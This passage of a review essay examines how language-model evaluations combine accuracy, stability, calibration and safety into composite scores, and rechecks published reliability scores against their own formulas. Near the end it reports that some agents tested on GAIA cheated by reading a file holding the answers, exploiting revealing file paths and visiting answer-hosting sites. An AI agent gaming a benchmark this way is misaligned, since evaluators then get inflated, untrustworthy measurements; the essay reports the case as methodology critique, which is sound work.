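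However, more flexible matching would still have counted most of these replies as wrong. Liu and Meng also searched for the correct label as a whole word anywhere in the reply, and found it in only about 22% of replies to the reworded questions that required a fixed answer. They describe the remaining 78% as having drifted entirely away from the set of possible answers. Because the two figures add up to 100%, the 78% may also include replies that named a wrong option. A judge model could recover only the replies that gave the correct answer in other words.

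The result also depends on whether the reworded prompts still clearly asked for only a label. If a paraphrase left out "answer with one word", a conversational reply would be reasonable, and the experiment would mainly have measured the effect of removing a format instruction. Liu and Meng report that task type predicted the failures better than model choice. Flawed prompts could explain this, although compact models might also share the same weakness.

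JudgeSense offers a cleaner test because its factuality task is effectively a set of true-or-false questions, and both wordings ask for YES or NO. Seventeen of the 24 judges counted for this task gave no unreadable replies or refusals. Their average effect is −0.067, slightly larger in magnitude than the −0.057 for all 24. On coherence, unreadable replies made up at most 0.2% of any counted judge's output. Errors in reading the replies therefore cannot explain the two effects that passed the study's threshold.

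Scoring errors may matter more for the two smaller effects. On relevance, 9.2% of the replies from the judge gemma-4-31b were unreadable, and its effect was −0.040. The study counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement, and subtracting the repeat agreement removes only part of the resulting error. Suppose a judge always gives the same readable verdict on an item under wording A and an unreadable reply every time under wording B. Its paraphrase agreement is 0 and its repeat agreement averages 0.5, so the effect is −0.5, even if the judge would have chosen the same passage under both wordings.

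Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem on the relevance task, where 32.7% of its replies were unreadable under one set of instructions and 12.2% under the other. Its measured effect was −0.158, but Bellibatlu and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of sensitivity to wording, because much of the difference reflects how many replies were readable.

They are less convincing when they claim that reading answers strictly protects the rest of their results from Hua and co-workers' criticism, because that criticism is aimed at rigid scoring. A better defence is that very few replies on factuality and coherence were unreadable.

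Bellibatlu and colleagues also reply that replacing a script with a judge model may move the sensitivity from the model under test to the judge. Their factuality result makes this a reasonable concern, because deciding whether a statement is true resembles grading an answer. But if a study keeps the judge's instruction fixed while varying the prompts of the model under test, the judge's sensitivity to its own instructions would not create differences between the scores for those prompts. That sensitivity would matter more when comparing results from research groups that use different grading instructions.

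Other evidence suggests that better grading reduces the apparent sensitivity without removing it. Faghih and colleagues required several judge models to agree on each grade, yet GPT-4.1's grades still differed between wordings on almost a third of the SimpleQA questions. But that study had no repeat baseline, so some of those changes may be random variation in the answers or the grades. Separating these two sources of variation would require sending each question to the model twice and each reply to the judges twice. Keeping the raw replies would also let researchers rescore them with another method and see how many of the apparent changes remain.

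## Ways of combining accuracy and stability in one score

Once a study has separated wording effects from noise, it has at least two numbers for each model, but someone choosing between models may want only one. Statisticians who rank countries by technology or competitiveness faced this problem long before language models existed. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers much of the general theory.

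### The case for one number and the case for several

If one model is more accurate and another more stable, the two measures alone don't determine which is better. Choosing a model still means trading some accuracy against stability. Writing down a formula before the tests makes that trade explicit and prevents the buyer from later favouring whichever measure suits a preferred supplier. A single score also gives a complete ranking and is easy to follow from one version of a model to the next. The OECD handbook lists tracking progress and communicating with the public among the advantages of composite scores.

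The main objection is that very different models can get the same score. A model with accuracy 0.90 and stability 0.60 has the same average, 0.75, as one with accuracy 0.60 and stability 0.90, so a developer who sees only the average cannot tell which problem to fix. The handbook quotes Sharpe's description of two camps. The "aggregators" think a summary number captures something real and attracts attention, while the "non-aggregators" would stop at the separate measures because they consider the weights arbitrary.

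Averages are especially bad at showing rare but severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score for agents but leave out safety. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. If safety were one of four equally weighted components, a drop in the safety score from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the composite by only 0.0025. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes mostly harmless failures with a few catastrophic ones as a common pattern in agents.

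A buyer can still choose an agent without combining the separate measures into one score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into regular use. A buyer could then rank the agents that pass by accuracy alone. However, this method rejects an agent that narrowly misses a minimum, however good it is otherwise, and gives no credit for more stability than required.

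Publishing the component scores next to the composite avoids much of the conflict, because readers can then apply their own weights or thresholds. The formula still matters for readers who look only at the ranking.

### Five rules for combining two measures

Let *a* be accuracy and *s* stability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the common ways to combine them:

- The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by two.
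- The product multiplies them. Its square root, the geometric mean, gives the same ranking.
- The harmonic mean is 2as / (a + s), which stays closer to the lower of the two values.
- The minimum is the lower of the two values.
- Joint success is the all-correct share from the section on stability measures, which counts a question only if every variant gets a correct answer.

A simple way to test any of these rules is to compare the scores it gives to a real model and to a system that ignores the question. Suppose a benchmark has four options per question and the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. A system that always answers "A" has an accuracy of 0.25 and a stability of 1.00, because rewording never changes its answer. Suppose the real model has an accuracy of 0.60 and a stability of 0.64.

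| Rule | Always "A" | Real model | Accuracy a perfectly stable system needs to tie with the real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.625 | 0.620 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.250 | 0.384 | 0.38 |
| Joint success | 0.250 | 0.420 | 0.42 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.400 | 0.619 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the useless system first, and all the other rules rank the real model first. The last column shows how far perfect stability can make up for poor accuracy. Under the arithmetic mean, a perfectly stable system can tie with the real model at an accuracy of 0.24, which is below chance, but under the minimum it needs 0.60.

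The rules also differ in how much an improvement in each component raises the combined score. For the system that always answers "A", one extra point of accuracy raises the arithmetic mean as much as one extra point of stability would. Under the product, it raises the score as much as four points of stability would, and under the harmonic mean, as much as sixteen. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, gives the general rule for the harmonic mean, in which a component's effective weight is inversely proportional to the square of its score. Under the minimum, only improving the weaker component raises the score.

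The OECD handbook illustrates the same point with two countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. A one-point increase in one of the first country's low scores raises its geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point increase in any of the second country's scores raises its geometric mean by 4%. Geometric averaging gives a country with uneven scores a strong incentive to improve its low ones.

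*ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long texts, uses the example of a model that scores 90, 90 and 30 in three categories. The arithmetic mean is 70. *ATLAS* gives the harmonic mean as 50.6, but its own formula gives 54.0. The geometric mean would be 62.4 and the minimum 30.

### What joint success measures

Joint success looks like the strictest of these rules because a single wrong variant fails the whole question. With only two variants per question, however, it can be calculated from accuracy and stability alone. A question that the model gets right in just one variant adds half a correct answer to average accuracy and nothing to joint success. If stability is the share of questions with both variants right or both wrong, then:

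joint success = a − (1 − s) / 2

This gives the 0.42 in the table. Judging tasks with two options provide real data for checking the formula. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two replies, showing each pair in both orders. On the MT-Bench benchmark, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 59.6% of the time and chose the same reply in both orders for 25.2% of the pairs. The formula gives a joint success of 22.2%, which matches the value they report.

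For two variants, joint success therefore ranks models the same way as an arithmetic mean that gives accuracy two-thirds of the weight and stability one-third. It handles the constant-answer system better than the equally weighted mean mainly because it gives accuracy more weight. With more than two variants, the two averages no longer determine joint success, which falls as the number of variants grows.

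Zheng and colleagues define "consistent accuracy" differently for four-option questions. They test all 24 orders of the options and count a question as correct if the most common choice is right. After training with their method, Qwen3-8B had an average accuracy of 42.3% on GPQA and a consistent accuracy of 56.7%. Joint success can never exceed average accuracy, so the two versions of "consistent accuracy" are not comparable.

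Their study also shows that comparing the content of the chosen options, instead of their letters, can expose a system that always gives the same letter. If a system always answers "A", each option comes first in 6 of the 24 orders, so the most common choice accounts for only a quarter of its answers. Its stability falls from 1.00 to 0.25, and the arithmetic mean of its accuracy and stability falls from 0.625 to 0.25. This works only if the test shuffles the options. Even then, a system that always chooses the longest option would still score 1.00 for stability.

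### Counting accuracy twice

Above 50% accuracy, agreement in correctness tends to rise with accuracy even if wording has no effect, as the earlier formula showed. A score that combines the two can therefore count the same improvement twice. The table applies that formula to equally hard questions.

| Accuracy | Expected agreement | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.625 | 0.44 |
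| 40% | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.93 |

When accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the composite gains about 0.19, of which 0.075 comes directly from accuracy and 0.11 from the increase in agreement. A developer could wrongly present this gain as progress in both accuracy and stability. At low accuracy, the composite can fall as accuracy rises. A model that gets everything wrong scores 0.50, more than one that is right 40% of the time.

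Changing the aggregation rule doesn't solve this. Over the same rise in accuracy, the product grows from 0.54 to 0.86 and joint success over two variants grows from 0.64 to 0.90. Joint success is less misleading, though, because it is simply the share of questions the model gets right in both variants. It misleads only if someone reads the increase as evidence of greater stability.

According to the OECD handbook, if two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the sum of their weights. The handbook also warns against automatically reducing the weight of correlated indicators. In one of its examples, the share of firms using the internet has a correlation of 0.88 with the share of firms that have a website, but someone building an index still has to decide whether these are one aspect of the subject or two. Accuracy and agreement are clearly different things, so dropping agreement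 would lose information.

Showing the agreement expected from accuracy alone next to the observed agreement is more informative. If accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and agreement rises from 0.68 to 0.92, the higher accuracy explains all but 0.015 of the 0.24 increase in agreement under these assumptions. Expected agreement is higher if questions differ in difficulty, so even the remaining 0.015 may not reflect a gain in stability.

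A related check is how well a single measure predicts the composite, since the composite adds less to a measure that explains more of its variance. *PRISM-VLM* reports that, across 42 models, a measure labelled q explained 75% of the variance in the composite under the arithmetic mean and 62% under the harmonic mean.

Double counting can also happen when one group has more measures than another. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of models that use software tools for financial tasks, calculates its overall score by averaging nine equally weighted measures. Six come from judge models and three from algorithms, so the judge models' measures make up 67% of the weight. Rabanser and colleagues avoid a similar problem by first averaging their two measures of how an agent's actions vary, so that together they count as one.

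In *FinTrace*, the imbalance had little effect on the ranking of 13 models. Balancing the groups only made two models in the middle swap places. The imbalance could matter much more if the judges shared a preference for one type of model.

### Weights as exchange rates

According to the OECD handbook, the weights in an arithmetic or geometric mean set how much of a gain in one measure makup for a loss in another, not how important each measure is. If accuracy has a weight of two-thirds and stability one-third, a gain of two points in stability offsets a loss of one point in accuracy in the arithmetic mean. A buyer can test a proposed weight by asking whether that trade would be acceptable.

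Zheng and colleagues also used RewardBench, where the model again chooses between two replies, to compare two ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their own method rewards the model for making the same choice whichever order the replies appear in. The older method, PIF, trains it to link each letter to the right option.

| | PIF | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Agreement between orders | 76.7% | 82.7% |
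| Arithmetic mean | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| Joint success | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| Minimum | 73.7% | 71.0% |

The new method's accuracy is 2.7 points lower and its agreement is 6 points higher, so it has the higher weighted mean as long as accuracy gets less than 69% of the weight. Joint success is equivalent to giving accuracy 67% of the weight, so the two methods almost tie on it. PIF scores higher when the combined score is the minimum of accuracy and agreement.

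Equal weights need a justification too, since they treat a one-point gain in accuracy as worth the same as a one-point gain in stability. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) averages its measures with equal weights but describes the result as a transparent baseline and a descriptive summary, without claiming that evidence supports the weights.

The handbook also describes methods in which weights do express importance. These compare models in pairs and add up the weights of the measures on which each model is better, regardless of the size of the difference. No measure should have more than half the weight, because it would then decide every comparison. The approach is almost useless when accuracy and stability are the only measures. If their weights are unequal, the heavier measure decides every comparison, and if they are equal, two models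 tie whenever each is better on one measure.

### Testing the weights

Since no weights are objectively correct, it helps to know how much the ranking depends on them. A random-weight test works as follows:

1. The researcher fixes the component scores and the aggregation rule.
2. A computer draws a random weight for each component and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It calculates every model's composite score and ranks the models.
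4. It repeats this thousands of times and records how often each pair of models changes order, as well as each model's best and worst rank.

The OECD handbook describes a simulation of this kind with 10,000 draws. The way the weights are drawn also affects the results. Drawing each weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and then dividing by the total produces roughly equal weights more often than extreme ones. A flat Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1, gives every combination of weights the same chance.

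With two components, no simulation is necessary. If all weights are equally likely, the system that always answers "A" beats the real model under the arithmetic mean for 50.7% of possible weightings, so either ranking is about equally likely. In the RewardBench example, the new method leads for 69% of weightings.

In the handbook's example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, changing the weighting method affected some countries' ranks more than others. Under five methods, Finland always came first (once tied with the United States and Sweden), while Norway ranked from 5th to 16th. A single figure for the stability of the whole ranking would hide this difference.

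The choice of aggregation rule needs the same kind of test. In *PRISM-VLM*, the rank correlation with the published ranking stayed at 0.94 or higher under other aggregation rules, but switching between the arithmetic and harmonic means moved some models by up to ten places. In *ATLAS*, which compared 26 models, no model moved more than three places when the arithmetic or geometric mean replaced the harmonic mean. Taking the minimum component score instead changed the order more. Such rankings are stable mostly when the same models do well on every component. The choice of rule most affects the ranks of models with uneven results, and a measure of stability also adds the most information about these models.

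A ranking that holds under random weights can still be due to chance. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, searched for the best combination of nine image classifiers for cervical cell samples. They scored the combinations on eight measures of accuracy and reliability, which they weighted in 5,000 random ways. The same pair of classifiers ranked first in 96.8% of the draws and whenever they left out one of the measures. Yet its advantage over the best single classifier was not statistically significant on any measure.

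These results are compatible because all 5,000 draws reuse the same measurements. If one system is ahead on every component by a tiny margin, it wins under every set of weights, even if the margins are due to chance. Random weights test how much the result depends on the choice of weights, so uncertainty in the data needs separate tests.

### When another model changes the ranking

Accuracy and agreement are both shares between 0 and 1, so they seem ready to combine. Other components, such as calibration error, need normalisation first. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers and is right 80% of the time has an error of 0.10. Lower values are better, and models often differ by only a few hundredths.

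A common solution is to divide each model's error by the error of the worst model in the comparison and subtract the result from 1. With this method, adding a third model can reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose model A has an error of 0.03 and scores 0.70 on each of the other two components, while model B has an error of 0.05 and scores 0.75 on each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
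| Calibration score if the worst error is 0.06 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Mean of the three components | **0.633** | 0.556 |
| Calibration score if the worst error is 0.30 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| Mean of the three components | 0.767 | **0.778** |

A leads until someone adds a badly calibrated model with an error of 0.30. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Dividing by a larger number shrinks the gap between their calibration scores from 0.333 to 0.067, which is too small to offset B's lead on the other two components. The order switches when the worst error passes 0.20. Both composites also rise sharply, which would look like progress on a chart of scores over time.

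Fixed reference points prevent this. If the calibration score is 1 minus the error, A scores 0.790 and B scores 0.817, whichever other models are included. But this scale makes calibration almost irrelevant, because errors of 0.03 and 0.05 become scores of 0.97 and 0.95. The choice of reference points therefore affects how much calibration counts, just as a weight does, and a test that varies the weights at random but keeps the normalisation fixed will not detect this effect.

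The OECD handbook discusses several other methods in which each score depends on the group being compared, and warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks. Min-max scaling gives the worst model 0 and the best 1 on each measure. Standardisation uses the group's average and spread, so adding a model changes the other models' scores here too.

Min-max scaling is especially awkward when scores are multiplied, because the worst model on any measure gets zero overall, even if it is only slightly behind. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which measures how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces zeros with one billionth before taking a geometric mean. This makes the calculation possible but hardly softens the penalty. An organisation with normalised scores of 1, 1 and 0 would get 0.001. If zeros were replaced with one thousandth instead, it would get 0.1, so its result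 depends on an arbitrary constant.

Combining ranks instead of scores removes the problem of different scales, but a model's result still depends on which other models are included. A popular rank-based measure is the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over all tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second model leads because it wins two of the three tests. Adding a model that scores 9 on every test produces a tie, and adding another like it puts the model with three 10s ahead.

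The weaker models beat the second model on its one bad test but never beat the first model. In a more extreme example from the OECD handbook, removing the last-placed of four countries reverses the order of the other three.

Similar effects occur on real leaderboards that rank models by people's votes on pairs of replies. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) measured how the ranking changes when particular models take part and found that 42% of the models it examined rose by at least one place because of a single other model. Claude models tended to have the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them took part in 14,000 comparisons, more than any other model.

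Rank-based rules can reverse the order of two models when a third joins, but they may still be worth using because they can be harder to rig by training on the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put that model at the top of the ranking. For the 57 subjects of MMLU, the median was 44.5 under the mean win rate, which is rank-based and was the hardest rule to rig, and 16 under the arithmetic mean.

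## Published reliability scores checked against their own formulas and data

Readers can check a composite score with a calculator if the paper prints both the formula and the component scores. Three recent papers print enough to check their scores for language models that answer questions, agents, and a system that checks texts against the law.

### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a Composite Reliability Score for language models that anyone can download. The score is the mean of three components, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

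- Calibration is 1 minus the model's calibration error divided by the largest error of any model in the study. The worst-calibrated model therefore always gets 0.
- Robustness is the retention ratio, perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy.
- Uncertainty shows how well the model's doubts separate its wrong answers from its right ones. It starts from the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer came with more uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the formula 2 × AUROC − 1 moves that to 0.

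The researchers tested ten models on five question sets (TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions, SQuAD 2.0, MedQA and ARC). They perturbed the questions in three ways. They swapped characters in 5% of the tokens, translated the questions into German and back, and ran TextFooler, an automated attack that replaces key words with synonyms. To estimate uncertainty, they compared the predictions of three versions of each model trained with different random seeds. They also ran one version ten times with a random tenth of its internal units switched off, but comparing the three versions worked better for every model. The paper does not explain where they obtained three separately trained versions of such large models.

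Salla and colleagues consider a model with a total score of 0.8 or more suitable for use with minimal supervision, and one with a score between 0.6 and 0.8 suitable for use with human oversight. They consider a model with a lower score unsuitable for safety-critical settings. They give no evidence for these thresholds.

Clean accuracy enters the score only as a divisor, so a system can score moderately well despite low accuracy. If the system from the previous section, which always answers "A" on a four-option test, also reported 25% confidence every time, its total would be 0.67. Its calibration would be perfect because it is right 25% of the time. Its robustness would be 1 because rewording never changes its answer, and its uncertainty score would be 0 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The total would put it in the middle tier, level with Kimi K2, the seventh-placed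 model in the study.

### Totals that do not follow from their components

All figures here come from the version of Salla and colleagues' preprint submitted on 30 December 2025, the only version listed in January 2026. For seven of the ten models, the printed total equals the mean of the three printed components. For the three lowest-ranked models, the printed total is higher than that mean.

| Model | Calibration | Robustness | Uncertainty | Mean of the three | Printed total |
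|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Correcting the totals leaves the ranking unchanged but moves Mistral-7B from the middle tier to the lowest. It also widens the gap between the best and worst models from 0.29 to 0.50.

Unequal weights cannot explain these totals, because a weighted average is never larger than its largest component. LLaMA-3-7B's printed total is 0.57, but its largest component is 0.54. Falcon-7B's printed total also exceeds its largest component, by 0.01.

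Salla and colleagues also print the calibration errors and AUROC values, so readers can recalculate two of the three components. The last column below combines the recalculated values with the printed robustness scores.

| Model | Calibration, printed | Calibration, by formula | Uncertainty, printed | Uncertainty, by formula | Total, printed | Total, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
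| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
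| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Apart from Falcon-7B's zero, the printed calibration scores are about twice what the formula gives. For example, Mistral-8x22B has an error of 0.031 and Falcon-7B, the worst model, has 0.062, so the formula gives Mistral-8x22B a score of 1 − 0.031 / 0.062 = 0.50.

Salla and colleagues state that the score uses recalibrated predictions, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it was right on separate data. The better of the two methods they tried lowers Mistral-8x22B's error to 0.025, which raises its calibration score to 0.60. The printed score of 0.91 would need an error of about 0.006. Recalibration also gives Qwen3-235B an error of 0.025, yet its printed score is 0.84. If the researchers divided recalibrated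 errors by the largest original error, Falcon-7B should have scored 0.16 instead of 0.

The printed calibration scores fit a different formula, a linear scale on which an error of 0.062 scores 0 and an error of 0.028 scores 1. Every score calculated this way is within 0.04 of the printed one. The paper describes no such scale, so this is only a guess at where the scores came from.

The printed uncertainty scores don't match the AUROC values they should be calculated from. DeepSeek R1 has the second-highest AUROC but is tied for sixth on the printed uncertainty score. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 2 both have an AUROC of 0.852, but their printed scores are 0.64 and 0.71. The formula is linear in AUROC, so neither rounding nor averaging over the five datasets could cause these mismatches.

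If both components are calculated with their formulas, no model reaches 0.8 and five of the ten fall below 0.6. DeepSeek R1 overtakes Qwen3-235B, and MiniMax-Text-01 overtakes Llama 4 Scout. Mistral-8x22B, the only model the paper recommends for use with minimal supervision, would lose that recommendation even with its recalibrated error, which would give it a score of 0.71.

The paper does not print clean accuracies, so readers cannot recalculate its robustness scores. It does report an accuracy loss of 6–7% for Mistral-8x22B and DeepSeek R1. If that is a share of clean accuracy, their robustness scores should be about 0.93, but the printed scores are 0.78 and 0.76. If it means percentage points, the two models must have answered only 25–32% of the original questions correctly, which would be surprisingly low for the best models in the study.

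These checks don't identify which numbers are wrong. The tables may come from a different version of the calculation than the one the formulas describe. Salla and colleagues link to their code, and rerunning it on the original outputs would be the best way to find out.

### A stable ranking with unstable tiers

Salla and colleagues support the score with several stability tests. They tried one set of weights that favours calibration (0.5 for calibration and 0.25 each for robustness and uncertainty) and one that favours robustness (0.5 for robustness, 0.3 for uncertainty and 0.2 for calibration). They report that the top three and bottom three models kept their order.

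No choice of weights could change the order of the bottom three models, because Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-7B and Falcon-7B rank third-last, second-last and last on all three printed components. Mistral-8x22B ranks first on all three, so the weights can't affect its place either. The order of second and third place depends on the weights. With the weights that favour calibration, the printed components put DeepSeek R1 ahead of Qwen3-235B (0.783 against 0.780). This contradicts the reported result, although a gap this small could come from rounding.

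The tiers change more easily than the ranking because they depend on the score's absolute value. With the weights that favour robustness, Mistral-8x22B falls from 0.81 to 0.79, which moves it from "minimal supervision" to "human oversight". The paper does not mention this change of tier.

The researchers also recalculated the score on 100 bootstrap samples and found a variance below 0.02 for the high-ranked models. They conclude that a difference between 0.75 and 0.76 is not meaningful. They probably mean a standard deviation of 0.02, since a variance of 0.02 equals a standard deviation of 0.14, which would make most of the ranking meaningless. But even with a standard deviation of 0.02, Mistral-8x22B's score would range from about 0.77 to 0.85, which includes values on both sides of the limit.

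Equal weights also do not give the components equal influence. The printed scores of the first and last models differ by 0.91 for calibration, 0.27 for robustness and 0.32 for uncertainty, so calibration accounts for about 60% of the gap between their totals. Yet their underlying calibration errors differ by only three percentage points, and Falcon-7B scores zero on calibration for an average mismatch of about six points between confidence and accuracy. Salla and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by the worst error can exaggerate small gaps. They argue that recalibration and averaging over datasets reduce the problem, and leave other scales to future work. Adding a worse-calibrated model would also change every total, as with other scores scaled to the worst model.

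### The Princeton score for agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University built their reliability score for agents from twelve measures in four groups. They borrowed the groups from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

| Group | What the researchers measure | Role in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, the same types of action, the same order of actions and similar costs | One-third |
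| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | One-third |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | One-third |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Reported separately |

After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100%. The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between this confidence and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure). At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

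The Princeton researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. They ran each task five times with the original instruction and used GPT-4o to create five reworded versions of that instruction.

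The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. They handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately than older ones did, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they would fail.

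The group keeps the safety score out of the average to avoid hiding rare disasters. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads the transcripts and rates the severity of each violation, which then counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This product is the average severity across all tasks, so the score can still hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. A buyer who wants to rule out disasters would have to look at the number of severe violations instead.

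### Accuracy inside the Princeton score

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes results for all 15 agents. Every overall score equals the mean of its three components to within rounding, and the consistency and robustness scores also match the values calculated from their parts.

Rabanser and colleagues' claim that the measures are independent of accuracy is more doubtful. An agent that always reports 100% confidence loses nothing when it succeeds and a full point when it fails, so its predictability score equals its accuracy. Real agents are less extreme, but all of them were severely overconfident on τ-bench, according to the paper. Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.90 with predictability and about 0.88 with the overall score.

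The agents also differ more on predictability than on the other components. The first and last agents in the table differ by 0.41 on predictability, 0.10 on consistency and 0.02 on robustness. About three-quarters of the gap in their overall scores therefore comes from predictability, the component most closely tied to accuracy.

An agent that always reports its average success rate *a* as its confidence, regardless of how each task went, gets a predictability score of 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.84 at 80% accuracy and 0.75 at 50%. Only three of the 15 agents beat this baseline for their own accuracy. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and scores 0.81. The least accurate succeeds on 16.7% and scores 0.43, while a constant answer of 16.7% would have scored 0.86. The baseline requires knowing the success rate in advance, but a developer could estimate it from earlier tasks.

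The main finding also needs some care because accuracy has more room to improve than reliability. The least accurate agent already has an overall reliability of 0.69, largely because its robustness is 0.92. The most accurate agent scores 63 points higher on accuracy but only 0.16 higher on reliability. As shares of the least accurate agent's distance from a perfect score, these gains are closer, at 76% and 52%. Reliability still lags, and the lack of progress on GAIA does not depend on this comparison.

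### A formula that counted every mixed result as zero

Rabanser and colleagues changed their formula for consistent results between the preprint and the final paper. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a web page that explains the measures, still printed the old version in March 2026. The old formula was:

consistency = 1 − (sample variance of the results) / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, and any negative value becomes 0. The score was meant to compare the observed variation with the largest variation possible at that success rate. When every result is either 0 or 1, the two are almost the same quantity. With K runs, the usual sample variance is p(1 − p) × K / (K − 1), so the ratio of observed to largest possible variation is K / (K − 1). This is always more than 1, which makes the score negative before it is set to 0. Every task with at least one success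 and one failure therefore scores 0, whether four out of five runs succeeded or only half did.

The old formula, averaged over tasks, gave the share of tasks on which all runs had the same result. This share depends on the number of runs, like the all-correct scores discussed earlier. The new formula, (2p − 1)² as described earlier, gives partial credit to mixed results. The table shows the average score under both formulas for an agent with a 90% chance of success on every run.

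| Runs per task | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

The old score falls to zero with more runs, even though the agent stays the same. The new score is higher with few runs and settles at 0.64 as the number grows. Researchers at Princeton University defend this by arguing that the score should describe the runs they observed, not estimate the result of unlimited runs. This is reasonable when every agent gets five runs, but nobody can compare the results with those of a study that used ten.

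An adjustment removes the dependence on the number of runs. If C is the published score and K is the number of runs, (K × C − 1) / (K − 1) equals the long-run value on average. With five runs, the adjustment lowers the top-ranked agent's score for consistent results from 0.83 to 0.79 and the lowest score in the table from 0.55 to 0.44, without changing the order of the agents.

The Princeton group credits four readers with finding the error, which they could do only because the group had published the formula. While preparing the final version, the group also discovered that agents could cheat on GAIA. A folder that agents could open contained a file with the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. An agent that looks up answers would seem both accurate and consistent, so no formula applied to its results would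 expose the cheating. The group blocked these ways of cheating before publishing the final results.

### Other differences between the formulas

The methodology page and the final paper differ on several other measures. To compare the types of action in two runs, the paper uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while the page uses its square root. If the divergence is 0.04, the paper's method gives a consistency of 0.96 and the page's gives 0.80. The page also compares action types only across successful runs, while the paper's formula covers all runs. For cost consistency, the paper's appendix restricts the comparison to successful runs and the page does not.

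The page and the paper also differ in how they measure whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds. The page gives half credit when a success and a failure have the same confidence, but the paper's formula gives none. An agent that reports the same confidence for every task would score 0.5 under the page's rule and 0 under the paper's. Anyone reproducing the scores would need the code to know which rule applies.

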